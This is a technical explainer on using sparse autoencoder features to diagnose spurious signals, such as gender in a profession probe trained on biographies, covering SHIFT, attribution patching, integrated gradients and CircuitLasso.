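# Sparse autoencoder features as a human-readable list of what a classifier may have learned

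## The problem: a classifier that fits its training data for the wrong reason

A classifier can reach high accuracy on its training data by using a property that its makers never meant it to use. If that property always accompanies the intended one, no one can tell from the data which of the two the classifier relies on. Sparse autoencoders may help diagnose this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that rewrites another model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. People can interpret some of these directions, such as one that responds to words about nursing and another that responds to female names. The interpretable directions that most affect the classifier's output give a person a list of properties it may be using, which they can then check.

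Marks, Rager and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT) in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025). The investigator lists the directions a classifier depends on, judges whether each is relevant to the task, and switches off the irrelevant ones. In their main test, on short professional biographies, this removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender.

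### Professors, nurses and gender

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected the biographies for *Bias in Bios* (2019) by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name, followed by "is a" and an occupation title. Their dataset contains 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations. A classifier receives each biography without its first sentence and has to predict the occupation stated there. For example, "nurse" is the right answer for a biography that mentions a degree with honours and years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. The gender labels are based on pronouns, so they take only two values.

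Marks and colleagues built two sets of biographies from two of the occupations, professor and nurse. The ambiguous set contains only male professors, labeled 0, and female nurses, labeled 1. The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Profession is the intended signal and gender is the spurious one. The two signals always agree in the ambiguous set but are independent in the balanced set.

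The classifier is a probe, meaning a linear classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Pythia-70M, a small open language model with 70 million parameters, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Marks and colleagues averaged the penultimate layer's activations over all the tokens of each biography, then fitted a logistic regression to the averages, using the labels of the ambiguous set. They trained only the probe's weights and left the language model unchanged.

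On the balanced set, the probe predicts profession with 61.9% accuracy and gender with 87.4%. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its lowest profession accuracy on any of the four groups, is 24.4%. Marks and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model of about two billion parameters. Because the four groups are equal in size, profession accuracy $P$ and gender accuracy $G$ determine how well the probe predicts profession on the groups it trained on and on those it never saw. Its average profession accuracy is $P + G - \tfrac{1}{2}$ on the two training groups and $P - G + \tfrac{1}{2}$ on the two unseen groups.

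| Classifier, scored on the balanced set (%) | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal profession classifier | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ideal gender classifier | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Probe on Pythia-70M | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Probe on Gemma-2-2B | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 | 99.6 | 35.8 |

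The Pythia probe classifies male professors and female nurses, the groups it was trained on, almost perfectly. For female professors and male nurses, its predictions match gender rather than profession about three-quarters of the time. It is therefore a gender classifier with some sensitivity to profession, even though its makers intended every training label to indicate profession.

The Gemma scores show how badly such a probe can go wrong, but they are little evidence of how badly it usually does. Probes on many of Gemma's layers did equally well on the ambiguous set, so Marks and colleagues looked at the balanced set for this one choice and took the layer whose probe generalized worst, because they wanted a testbed with room for improvement. For Pythia, they chose the layer by accuracy on the ambiguous set alone, as someone without balanced data would have to.

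A probe trained on the balanced set reaches 93.0% accuracy for profession with the same language model, so Pythia's activations do carry information about profession. The first probe's training did not favor that information because its labels were ambiguous.

### Why accuracy cannot settle the question

Every biography in the ambiguous set describes a male professor or a female nurse, so its profession label and gender label are the same number. Any prediction that is correct for one label is therefore correct for the other, and an ideal profession classifier and an ideal gender classifier both score 100%. Testing on a held-back part of the set or collecting more biographies of the same kind does not help tell them apart, because the two labels still match.

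Marks and colleagues engineered perfect agreement as a worst case, but milder versions also arise unintentionally. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained an image network on chest X-rays pooled from two sources. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. The network's AUC, the chance that it scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it, was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

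Two further comparisons explain most of the gap. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues scored the pooled network within each hospital separately, its AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733. Much of the pooled AUC therefore came from telling the hospitals apart, which a separate network could do for more than 99.9% of the images from those two sources. Testing only on pooled data would have overstated the system's performance.

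Text models have the same problem. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of restaurant reviews filtered so that every positive review mentioned ambiance and no negative one did. A model trained on these reviews learned to predict a positive verdict whenever "ambiance" appeared. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) applies the same method to the later training stage in which a language model learns to prefer some answers to others. The preferred answers always contain an irrelevant token or pattern, such as a date, and the rejected ones never do.

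One response is to search the training data for every attribute that correlates with the label, but this does not show which of them the classifier uses. *UNMASK* (2026) formally distinguishes spurious correlation in the data from a model's reliance on it. An attribute value $a$ is spuriously correlated with a label $y$ when $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$, and a trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that meet this condition. Male professors and female nurses presumably differ in many ways besides gender and profession, such as the institutions they mention or the length of their biographies. A table of correlations would include all of these differences, whether or not the probe had learned to use them.

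### Why most remedies need labels that break the tie

Nearly all of the large literature on making classifiers robust to spurious signals assumes some disambiguating labels, meaning labels on examples where the intended and spurious signals disagree. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the intended signal predicts the training labels perfectly, the spurious signal predicts them imperfectly, and a learner can use the minority of examples where the two conflict.

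The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so two of the four groups are empty and the standard methods fail. Some train the classifier to maximize its worst-group accuracy, which can't be measured on an empty group. Others give rare groups more weight, which has no effect on a group with no examples. Concept erasure deletes the direction in the activations that separates men from women. In the ambiguous set, the same direction separates professors from nurses, so a method that estimates it there deletes the intended signal along with the spurious one.

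Deleting gendered words from the text is a crude and only partly effective remedy, because other words also indicate gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mr" from the full dataset. For each occupation, they measured the gender gap, which is the difference between how often their neural network recognized the women in that occupation and how often it recognized the men. The correlation between this gap and the share of women in the occupation was 0.82 with those words present and still 0.74 without them. The remedy also requires someone to suspect beforehand that the classifier is using gender.

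Disambiguating labels are often easy to collect, and where they are, collecting them is probably the better course. Anyone worried about gender in this example could fix the problem with a few hundred biographies of female professors. This approach fails when nobody has thought of the spurious signal, because then nobody knows which examples to collect. It also fails when the labels cannot be obtained. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks where overseers can check the outcome on easy cases but lack the ground truth on exactly those cases they do not understand. Marks and colleagues also argue that what is wrong with an unintended signal is that nobody intended it, and a method that can reject the signal only when it predicts the labels poorly does not test for that.

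### Two classifiers with the same behavior

Samuel Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, describes the general problem as discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers. Two classifiers $C_1$ and $C_2$ are behaviorally identical on a distribution of inputs if $C_1(s) = C_2(s)$ for every input $s$ from that distribution. An instance of the problem starts with a task described in words, such as "name this person's profession", which implies a full distribution $D$ of inputs with correct labels. One classifier performs this task, at least approximately, while the other performs a related but different task and is less accurate on $D$. Their outputs are the same on $D_a$, an ambiguous part of $D$. The investigator can sample from $D_a$ and inspect the classifiers' internal activations, and must determine which classifier is more accurate on all of $D$.

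The problem has two versions, which differ in what else the investigator may see. In the hard version, there is no classification data from outside $D_a$. In the relaxed version, the investigator may also see unlabeled inputs from outside $D_a$, including those on which the classifiers disagree. This makes the problem much easier, because seeing two classifiers disagree on female professors and male nurses strongly suggests that one of them relies on gender. Both versions allow unlabeled general text, such as the language model's original training corpus, and both rule out labeled examples on which the classifiers differ, since those would reveal the answer.

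The biography experiment belongs to the hard version, except that there is only one classifier to judge and no sound one to compare it with, which if anything makes the job harder. The two versions are also less distinct than their definitions suggest. General web text contains female professors, so an investigator who uses it to work out what a direction in the model responds to is indirectly using those examples. This probably matters little here, because a direction that responds to "she" looks much the same in web text as in the ambiguous biographies. The biographies alone could not rule out that the direction responds to "she" only when it refers to a nurse, but few people would take that possibility seriously. With subtler signals, such possibilities could be harder to dismiss.

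*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general argument for examining internal activations as well as outputs. If two hypotheses about a model predict the same outputs throughout an evaluation, no analysis of those outputs can separate them. Observing internal states as well can separate them if the hypotheses correspond to systematically different computations. Two probes on the same frozen language model share all computation up to the last step and differ only in which directions of the activation space they read, so the investigator needs a way to say what those directions stand for.

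### From neurons to a dictionary

A natural first step is to inspect single neurons, each of which is one coordinate of an activation vector. Most neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues show a neuron with a strong effect on the biography classifier that responds to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to tokens containing capital letters or numbers. It is unclear from this whether the classifier uses the neuron to detect gender or profession. Marks and colleagues also asked machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety to rate how interpretable various units were, from 0 to 100. The neurons with the largest estimated effects on the biography task averaged 36.0, and the corresponding sparse autoencoder directions averaged 81.5. A wider public might well find both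 kinds harder to interpret.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a model stores more properties than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out the arithmetic. Suppose property $j$ is present with strength $a_j$ and has the unit-length direction $\mathbf{u}_j$, so that the activation is $\sum_j a_j \mathbf{u}_j$. Reading off property $i$ by projecting onto its direction gives

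$$a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle \mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{u}_j \rangle\, a_j .$$

The second term is interference from the other properties present. It stays small if few properties are present at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular. A text about nursing is rarely also about the Byzantine Empire, so the directions for these two topics can overlap slightly without causing much interference. But the individual neurons are hard to interpret, because each neuron is one coordinate axis and many of these directions have a component along it.

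A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ from one place in the model and decomposes it as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}).$$

The unit-length directions $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the same for every input and together form the dictionary. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x}) \geq 0$ measures how strongly direction $i$ is active on input $\mathbf{x}$, and it is zero for most $i$. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The SAE error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

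Two sets of weights do the work. An encoder computes the activations of the dictionary directions from $\mathbf{x}$, in the simplest case as $\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}_E)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. A decoder, whose columns are the $\mathbf{v}_i$, adds the active directions back up into a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training adjusts both to minimize

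$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation and so drives most of the $f_i$ to zero, with $\lambda$ setting its strength. The directions must keep unit length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the $\mathbf{v}_i$ longer and the $f_i$ smaller. Without the penalty, many different sets of directions would reconstruct the activations equally well, and there would be no reason for the ones that training found to mean anything.

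The L1 penalty also shrinks activations that ought to be large. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) also describes a common alternative that drops the penalty and builds the sparsity into the encoder. A function called TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the others to zero, and training minimizes only the reconstruction loss. The designer then chooses how many directions may be active instead of how heavily to penalize activations.

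For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues used the L1 version and trained separate dictionaries for the input embeddings and, in every layer, for the attention block's output, the feed-forward block's output, and the running total to which these blocks add. Each dictionary has 64 times as many directions as the activation has dimensions. They trained each one on about two billion tokens from The Pile, a general collection of documents, without using any profession labels.

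The decomposition suits probes well because a probe is linear. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be the probe's weight vector and $c$ its constant, and let bars denote averages over the tokens of a biography. With a dictionary for the layer that the probe reads, the probe's score splits into

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{x}} + c = \sum_i \bar{f}_i\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i) + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}} + c .$$

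Each direction in the dictionary contributes separately to the score, and $\mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}$ is the part that no direction accounts for. It may be small or large, and someone who reads only the dictionary cannot tell what that part contains.

### A feature is a hypothesis

The word "feature" is ambiguous in this literature because some writers use it for something in the model and others for an idea in the reader's head. Peng and colleagues distinguish the two. A feature is numerical, and in this report it means one direction in the dictionary together with its activation on an input. A concept is a property of inputs that a person can state in words, such as "mentions nursing". A feature is interpretable to the extent that its values track the presence or absence of a single concept. Some features match a concept well, some match one badly, and some match nothing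 that anyone can name.

When an investigator writes "female names" next to a feature, the label is a conjecture about what the feature responds to. The investigator is also conjecturing that the classifier uses the feature. The dictionary gives no direct evidence for that, because it describes the language model's activations on general text. A feature for female pronouns shows that Pythia represents female pronouns, which it did before anyone trained a probe on professors and nurses. Showing that the feature's activation predicts the classifier's output isn't enough either, because every good gender feature and every good profession feature predicts the output on the ambiguous set. Zhao raises the same objection to using probes as evidence, because a probe can track a concept in the activations that the model never uses.

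The dictionary is also only one of several that the autoencoder could have learned. If two properties always occur together in the autoencoder's training text, no reconstruction loss can reliably separate them, and a single feature may represent both. This is a good reason to train on general text, where many professors are women, rather than on the ambiguous biographies. Zhao therefore treats a sparse autoencoder as a source of proposals that each need a causal test.

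The basic causal test is ablation, which fixes a feature's activation at zero or at its average, so that it carries no information about the input, and measures how the classifier's output changes. The rest of the sum, including the SAE error, stays in place. A large change is evidence that the classifier was using the feature on those inputs. A small change is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because a second feature with much the same content may have compensated. Ablation needs no disambiguating labels, so an investigator who has only male professors and female nurses can still run it. But there are 64 features for every dimension, at every place in the model that has a dictionary, so ablating them one at a time over thousands of biographies is slow, and reading them all is infeasible.

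## Listing the features the classifier depends on

The Pythia-70M probe reads the penultimate layer, so features in the last layer cannot affect it. The earlier parts of the model still have 16 dictionaries of 32,768 features each, or 524,288 features in total. Most of these features are zero on any given token, and ablating them there changes nothing, so an investigator can ignore them. The investigator then estimates how much the classifier's output depends on each remaining feature and reads only the features with the largest scores.

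### The effect of ablating one feature

Marks and colleagues rank features by an estimate of their indirect effect. This is the change in some number $m$, computed from the model's output, when an experimenter overrides one internal quantity $a$ and lets the rest of the model run on from there. With two inputs, $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{patch}}$, the experimenter runs the model on the first but gives $a$ the value it takes on the second:

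$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; s_{\text{clean}}, s_{\text{patch}}) = m\big(s_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(s_{\text{clean}}).$$

For example, let the inputs be "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let $m$ be the log probability of "are" as the next word minus that of "is". If $a$ is a neuron and the replacement raises $m$ sharply, the neuron strongly influences whether the model continues with a singular or a plural verb.

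Biographies do not come in such pairs. To write a pair that differs only in the spurious signal, the investigator would already have to know what that signal is. Marks and colleagues therefore ablate each feature to zero, which requires only one input:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i(s) = m\big(s \mid \mathrm{do}(f_i = 0)\big) - m(s).$$

They suggest setting $m$ to the loss $-\log C(y \mid s)$, where $C(y \mid s)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label $y$. The loss is near zero when the classifier confidently predicts the correct label, so a positive indirect effect means the feature was helping the classifier predict that label. Profession and gender agree throughout the ambiguous set, so features for either can have a positive indirect effect.

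### Two estimates from gradients

The exact calculation takes a separate run of the model for every active feature on every biography. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposes a linear estimate that covers all of them together. A backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients during training, gives the slope of $m$ with respect to every internal quantity at once. Attribution patching multiplies each slope by the size of the proposed change. For ablation to zero, the change is $-f_i$, and the estimate is

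$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i = -f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} = -f_i\,(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m \cdot \mathbf{v}_i).$$

The second form holds because a small increase in $f_i$ moves the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ along the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_i$. Comparing two inputs takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many features there are. Ablation to zero does not need the second forward pass, because the replacement value is known in advance. For GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers, Nanda estimates that scoring every attention head at every position of a 100-token text is about 30,000 times faster this way than by exact replacement.

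The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays the same as the feature is reduced to zero. In an invented example, a classifier's score for the correct label is 4, and one feature contributes 3 of that. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-4}) = 0.018$. Ablating the feature lowers the score to 1 and raises the loss to $\log(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.313$, so the true effect is 0.295. But the loss curve is almost flat at a score of 4, so the estimate based on the slope there is only 0.054. The biography probe classifies nearly all of its training groups correctly, so the same flattening could easily affect the estimates for its features.

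Integrated gradients, the second approximation, averages the slope over several points on the way from the ablated value to the original one. Marks and colleagues use ten equally spaced points:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}^{\,\text{ig}}_i = -f_i \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{\frac{k}{10} f_i}.$$

In the invented case this gives 0.334, which is 13% too high but far closer to the truth than 0.054.

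The better estimate takes more compute. Features that do not depend on one another, such as those of a single dictionary, can share the same ten steps, but features further along in the model need their own. The extra compute therefore grows with the number of steps times the number of successive stages in the model. Working through Pythia's 16 dictionaries one at a time would take about 160 forward and backward passes per batch of biographies, while attribution patching needs one of each. In an earlier version of their paper, Marks and colleagues explain that they could use integrated gradients because their models were small.

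### Where attribution patching goes wrong

Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 sentences from a grammar task. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and most SAE errors, but it underestimated effects in the first feed-forward block and in the early layers' running total, the vector to which each block adds its output. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, so Marks and colleagues used that method for the rest of their experiments, including the one on biographies.

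Nanda studied whole components of GPT-2 Small instead of dictionary features, found that the linear estimate was inaccurate in the same places, and offers an explanation. A linear estimate works best for small changes, and each layer rescales the running total before using it, so a change's size matters relative to that total. Early in the model the total has few contributions, so removing one is a large change. The first feed-forward block in that model also seems to work as an extension of the token embeddings. A linear estimate would then be a poor guide to the effect of changing its output, because that output resembles a choice among some 50,000 tokens more than a quantity that varies smoothly.

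Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, identify two more reasons why the method misses important components, in addition to the problem with early layers. An attention weight may already be so close to its maximum that a small change to its inputs barely moves it, although a large change would. A component may also raise the output by one route and lower it by another, so that the two effects nearly cancel and a modest error in estimating either can hide the true total.

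Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error, mostly on attention heads and neurons. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects across 14 combinations of model and task. Integrated gradients with ten steps reduced the error from 18% to 3% when GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the right name, but only from 69% to 64% when Pythia-410M had to recall a fact. For Pythia-410M on the name task, the least reliable estimates were in layers 11 to 15, near the middle of the model, so correcting the early layers may not make the ranking reliable.

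This kind of error can drop a feature from a list with a fixed cut-off. One attention head in GPT-2 ranks seventh by its exact effect on the name task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Nanda considers such misses worse than false alarms and recommends using the method to choose candidates, then checking the top ones by exact replacement. That check removes features that scored too high but doesn't recover those missing from the top candidates.

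Zhang and Wang partly address this problem by using one more backward pass to compute the estimate's second-order term, which accounts for how the slope itself changes. The larger this term is relative to the first-order estimate, the less reliable that estimate is. In the invented case above, the second-order term is 0.079 and the first-order estimate is 0.054. Their ratio is about 1.5, well over the 0.3 at which Zhang and Wang recommend a closer look, but adding the term raises the estimate only to 0.133, less than half the true effect. On Pythia-410M, the 0.3 threshold flags 89% of the components whose error exceeds half their true effect, but about two-thirds of all flagged components are false alarms. The method is useful mainly for larger models. At eight billion parameters, running integrated gradients on one attention head at a time would take about 25 GPU-days per task, while the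 second-order correction takes between 2 and 29 GPU-hours. It is less clear how well the correction works for dictionary features, because a sparse autoencoder's encoder adds its own nonlinearity.

### A simpler score for a probe

Most of these difficulties disappear if the dictionary decomposes the same activations that the probe reads. Nothing nonlinear then lies between a feature and the probe's score, and the slope is constant. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, use this arrangement to compare the quality of different dictionaries. They apply the probe directly to the sparse autoencoder's output and give each feature the attribution score

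$$I_i = (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{P})\,(\bar{a}_{i,\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{i,\text{neg}}).$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction ($\mathbf{v}_i$ in the earlier formulas) and $\mathbf{P}$ is the probe's weight vector ($\mathbf{w}$ earlier). The two averages are the feature's mean activations on positive-class and negative-class inputs. The first factor measures how much one unit of the feature changes the probe's score, and the second measures how much more active the feature is, on average, for the positive class.

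The following numbers are invented. Female nurses are the positive class and male professors the negative one.

| Feature (invented) | $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{P}$ | Mean on female nurses | Mean on male professors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "she/her" | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52 |
| "hospital" | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60 |
| "punctuation" | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 × 0.0 = 0 |

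The third line shows why the score needs the difference between the averages. The punctuation feature has the largest $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{P}$ of the three, so a ranking by that alone would put it first. A ranking by average contribution on nurses would put it second, with 0.9, ahead of "hospital" with 0.72. But it adds the same 0.9 to the average score of both classes, so it does not help the probe tell them apart. Karvonen and colleagues include the difference to filter out features that are active equally often in both classes. The loss used by Marks and colleagues has a similar effect when the classes are equally large. Ablating the punctuation feature lowers every score, which makes the classifier less accurate on nurses and more accurate on professors, and the two changes roughly cancel in the average.

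The probe can still respond to punctuation when the punctuation feature has a score of zero. It gives a higher score to a biography with an unusual number of commas, which could change the result in a borderline case. The first two lines also don't show which signal the makers intended the probe to use. The probe in this example depends more on "she/her" than on "hospital", and only someone who knows the task can say that it should be the reverse.

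The scores have another useful property, which follows from the decomposition of the probe's score. If $\bar{z}$ is the probe's average score for a class and $\bar{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}$ the average SAE error, the constants cancel and

$$\bar{z}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{z}_{\text{neg}} = \sum_i I_i + \mathbf{P}\cdot(\bar{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}_{\text{neg}}).$$

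An investigator can therefore calculate how much of the gap between the classes a list accounts for. The three invented features add up to 2.12, so if the whole gap were 3.0, the other 0.88 would come from features off the list and from the SAE error. When a large share of the gap comes from the SAE error, adding more features to the list will not account for that share.

### Choices that shape the list

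The shortcut works only for a dictionary at the probe's own layer. For any other layer, Karvonen and colleagues note, the investigator has to go back to attribution patching, which requires additional passes through the model. The main decision is therefore how many dictionaries to use. Marks and colleagues used every dictionary before the probe. Karvonen and colleagues found that one was enough for good results on the same task if it was a newer type, such as TopK.

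Using dictionaries from several layers can show how a signal enters the model, because early features often respond to particular words. It also fills the list with repeats, since the model may carry its representation of "she" from one layer to the next. Adding the scores of these repeats does not give a meaningful total. Nanda points out that linear estimates can be summed within a layer but not across layers, where a later component passes on the effect of an earlier one. For a linear probe, a single good dictionary at the layer the probe reads seems the better starting point. Dictionaries from earlier layers can be added if the list is hard to interpret.

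There may also be several dictionaries for the same place in the model. For Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection with several dictionaries for each block that differ mainly in how many features are active at once. They chose the ones closest to 100 active features per token because Neuronpedia, the website where they read the features, displays those.

The next choice is how to combine a feature's effects within a text. In a set of template sentences, the subject is always in the same position, so a feature can sensibly be scored separately at each position. Biographies have no such template, so Marks and colleagues add up a feature's effects over all the tokens of a biography and then average over biographies, which puts each feature on the list once. The sum suits a probe that averages activations over tokens. If a pronoun feature is active on 10 of 100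 tokens, each occurrence contributes only a hundredth of its activation to the average, and no single token would look important.

Averaging over biographies can hide features that matter only in rare cases. A feature with an effect of 2.0 on one biography in fifty and none on the others has an average effect of 0.04, so a cut-off of 0.1 would drop it, even though it may decide the outcome wherever it occurs. To catch such features, an investigator could also rank features by their largest effects on individual biographies.

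No one has a principled rule for where to cut the list. Marks and colleagues kept Pythia features whose average effect exceeded 0.1 in either direction. Karvonen and colleagues kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. They found that they needed more features for larger models, and they call the right number an open problem.

In Marks and colleagues' grammar experiments, a short list was long enough to disrupt a behavior but far too short to reproduce it. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", they set the cut-off so that a person could annotate every entry: 86 for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, including SAE errors. When they fixed everything off the list at its average value, the models kept about 21% of their performance, where 0% is the level they reach with everything at its average. Yet ablating only a few of the top entries, and leaving the rest of the model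 alone, eliminated the models' performance on the grammar tasks. Someone who wants to remove a spurious signal mainly needs a list long enough to disrupt the behavior, but should not take a short list for a full account of the classifier.

### The lists for the two models

For the biography classifiers, this procedure gave 67 features for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B. The Pythia list contains about one in 7,800 of the features that could have affected the probe. Many of them detect gendered pronouns or names. A few concern the profession, including one that responds to words about nursing and another to passages on science and academia. One would expect this mix from a probe that predicts gender much better than profession, although nothing in the procedure refers to gender.

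The shorter Gemma list does not mean that the larger model's probe relies on fewer properties, because the two models have different dictionaries and the length of each list depends on the cut-off. Marks and colleagues also left out some Gemma features by hand. These features are active almost exclusively on the special token that opens every text, and they can have large indirect effects, but nobody could interpret them. Leaving them out was probably harmless. The model processes the opening token before it has seen any of the biography, so these features have the same activation there for professors and nurses. Their difference-of-means scores would therefore be near zero, except to the extent that the length of a biography changes the average.

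### Building the list by regression

CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduced, does without gradients through the language model. It runs the model once on each biography, averages the feature activations at one layer over the tokens, and fits a lasso regression from these averages to the labels. A lasso is a linear regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients. With $\ell$ for the prediction loss, it finds

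$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\beta}} = \arg\min_{\boldsymbol{\beta}} \sum_s \ell\Big(y_s, \sum_i \beta_i \bar{f}_i(s)\Big) + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i| .$$

The penalty drives most coefficients to zero or close to it. The list consists of the features with the largest absolute coefficients. A person picks out the ones related to gender and sets them to zero. Yin and colleagues compared this method with their own run of SHIFT on three models, the largest of which was Gemma-2-9B, with about nine billion parameters. The times below exclude the time people spent interpreting features.

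| Model | SHIFT: features | SHIFT: seconds | CircuitLasso: features | CircuitLasso: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 49 | 257.6 | 41 | 36.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65 | 371.2 | 55 | 47.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71 | 908.4 | 59 | 107.4 |

CircuitLasso was seven to eight times as fast. It saved under four minutes on the smallest model and about 13 on the largest, which is little compared with the time a person needs to read dozens of features. The saving would matter more to someone building lists for hundreds of classifiers. The length of a list is also unstable. The original SHIFT experiments gave 67 and 46 features for the first two models, unlike the counts in the table, and a different cut-off would be enough to explain the gap.

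Without the gender features, CircuitLasso's classifier did well on the balanced set, particularly after Yin and colleagues refitted it to the remaining features.

| CircuitLasso on the balanced set (%) | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Profession, refitted | Worst group, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 90.5 | 50.1 | 75.8 | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.5 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 95.1 | 92.9 |
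| Gemma-2-9B | 81.5 | 50.3 | 69.8 | 96.9 | 91.5 |

Profession accuracies after refitting are about one percentage point higher than SHIFT's in the same comparison. Yin and colleagues argue for their method on the basis of its speed and treat any advantage in accuracy as a side benefit.

These scores are for a different classifier from the one under investigation. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the lasso is equivalent to training a sparse linear classifier on the features. They then edit and test that new classifier, not the original probe. This is adequate for someone who just wants a profession classifier that ignores gender, but the high accuracy is not evidence that the list correctly describes what an existing probe has learned.

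### Features that predict the label but go unused

A feature predicts the label if its activation differs between the classes. For the probe to use the feature, changing that activation must also change the probe's score. The attribution score has one factor for each condition. For example, the invented table could include a feature for words about marriage, with a mean of 1.6 on female nurses and 0.1 on male professors. This feature would predict the label nearly as well as "she/her". If its direction were at right angles to the probe's weights, $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{P}$ would be zero and so would its attribution score, but a regression on the labels could still rank it near the top.

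Training can easily leave such a feature unused. Once the pronouns separate the two classes, the loss is small, and using further evidence would barely reduce it. When several features carry nearly the same information, the lasso penalty favors keeping one or two of them, which may not be the ones the probe uses. A feature's absence from the lasso's list is therefore also weak evidence about whether the probe uses it. Yin and colleagues warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects.

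On the ambiguous set, this difference determines whether a list can diagnose anything. A regression from the features of the ambiguous biographies to their labels doesn't use a probe, so it produces the same list for the gender-dependent probe and the one that Marks and colleagues trained on balanced data. The attribution scores differ because each probe has its own weights $\mathbf{P}$. Fitting the lasso to a probe's predicted labels would hardly help, since a probe that is nearly always right on these biographies predicts nearly the same labels. Its numerical scores contain more information, but a regression on them would still have to choose among correlated features. Anyone who has a linear probe can read its weights directly and doesn't need to infer them from its outputs.

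## Reading each feature and deciding whether it is spurious

The ranking gives the investigator 67 features for the Pythia classifier and 46 for the Gemma one, each known only by its location in the model and an index number. Someone then has to work out what each feature represents and decide whether a profession classifier should use it.

### What the judge sees

Neuronpedia shows two kinds of evidence about a feature. The first is passages from a large general corpus where the feature is most active, with the active tokens marked. The second is a list of words the feature promotes, meaning words it makes more likely to come next. If $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the vector the language model uses to score token $t$ at its output, each unit of the feature's activation adds about $\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}_i$ to that token's score. This calculation leaves out what later layers do with the feature,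 and it concerns the language model's next word rather than the probe's output, so a promoted word is only a clue to the feature's meaning.

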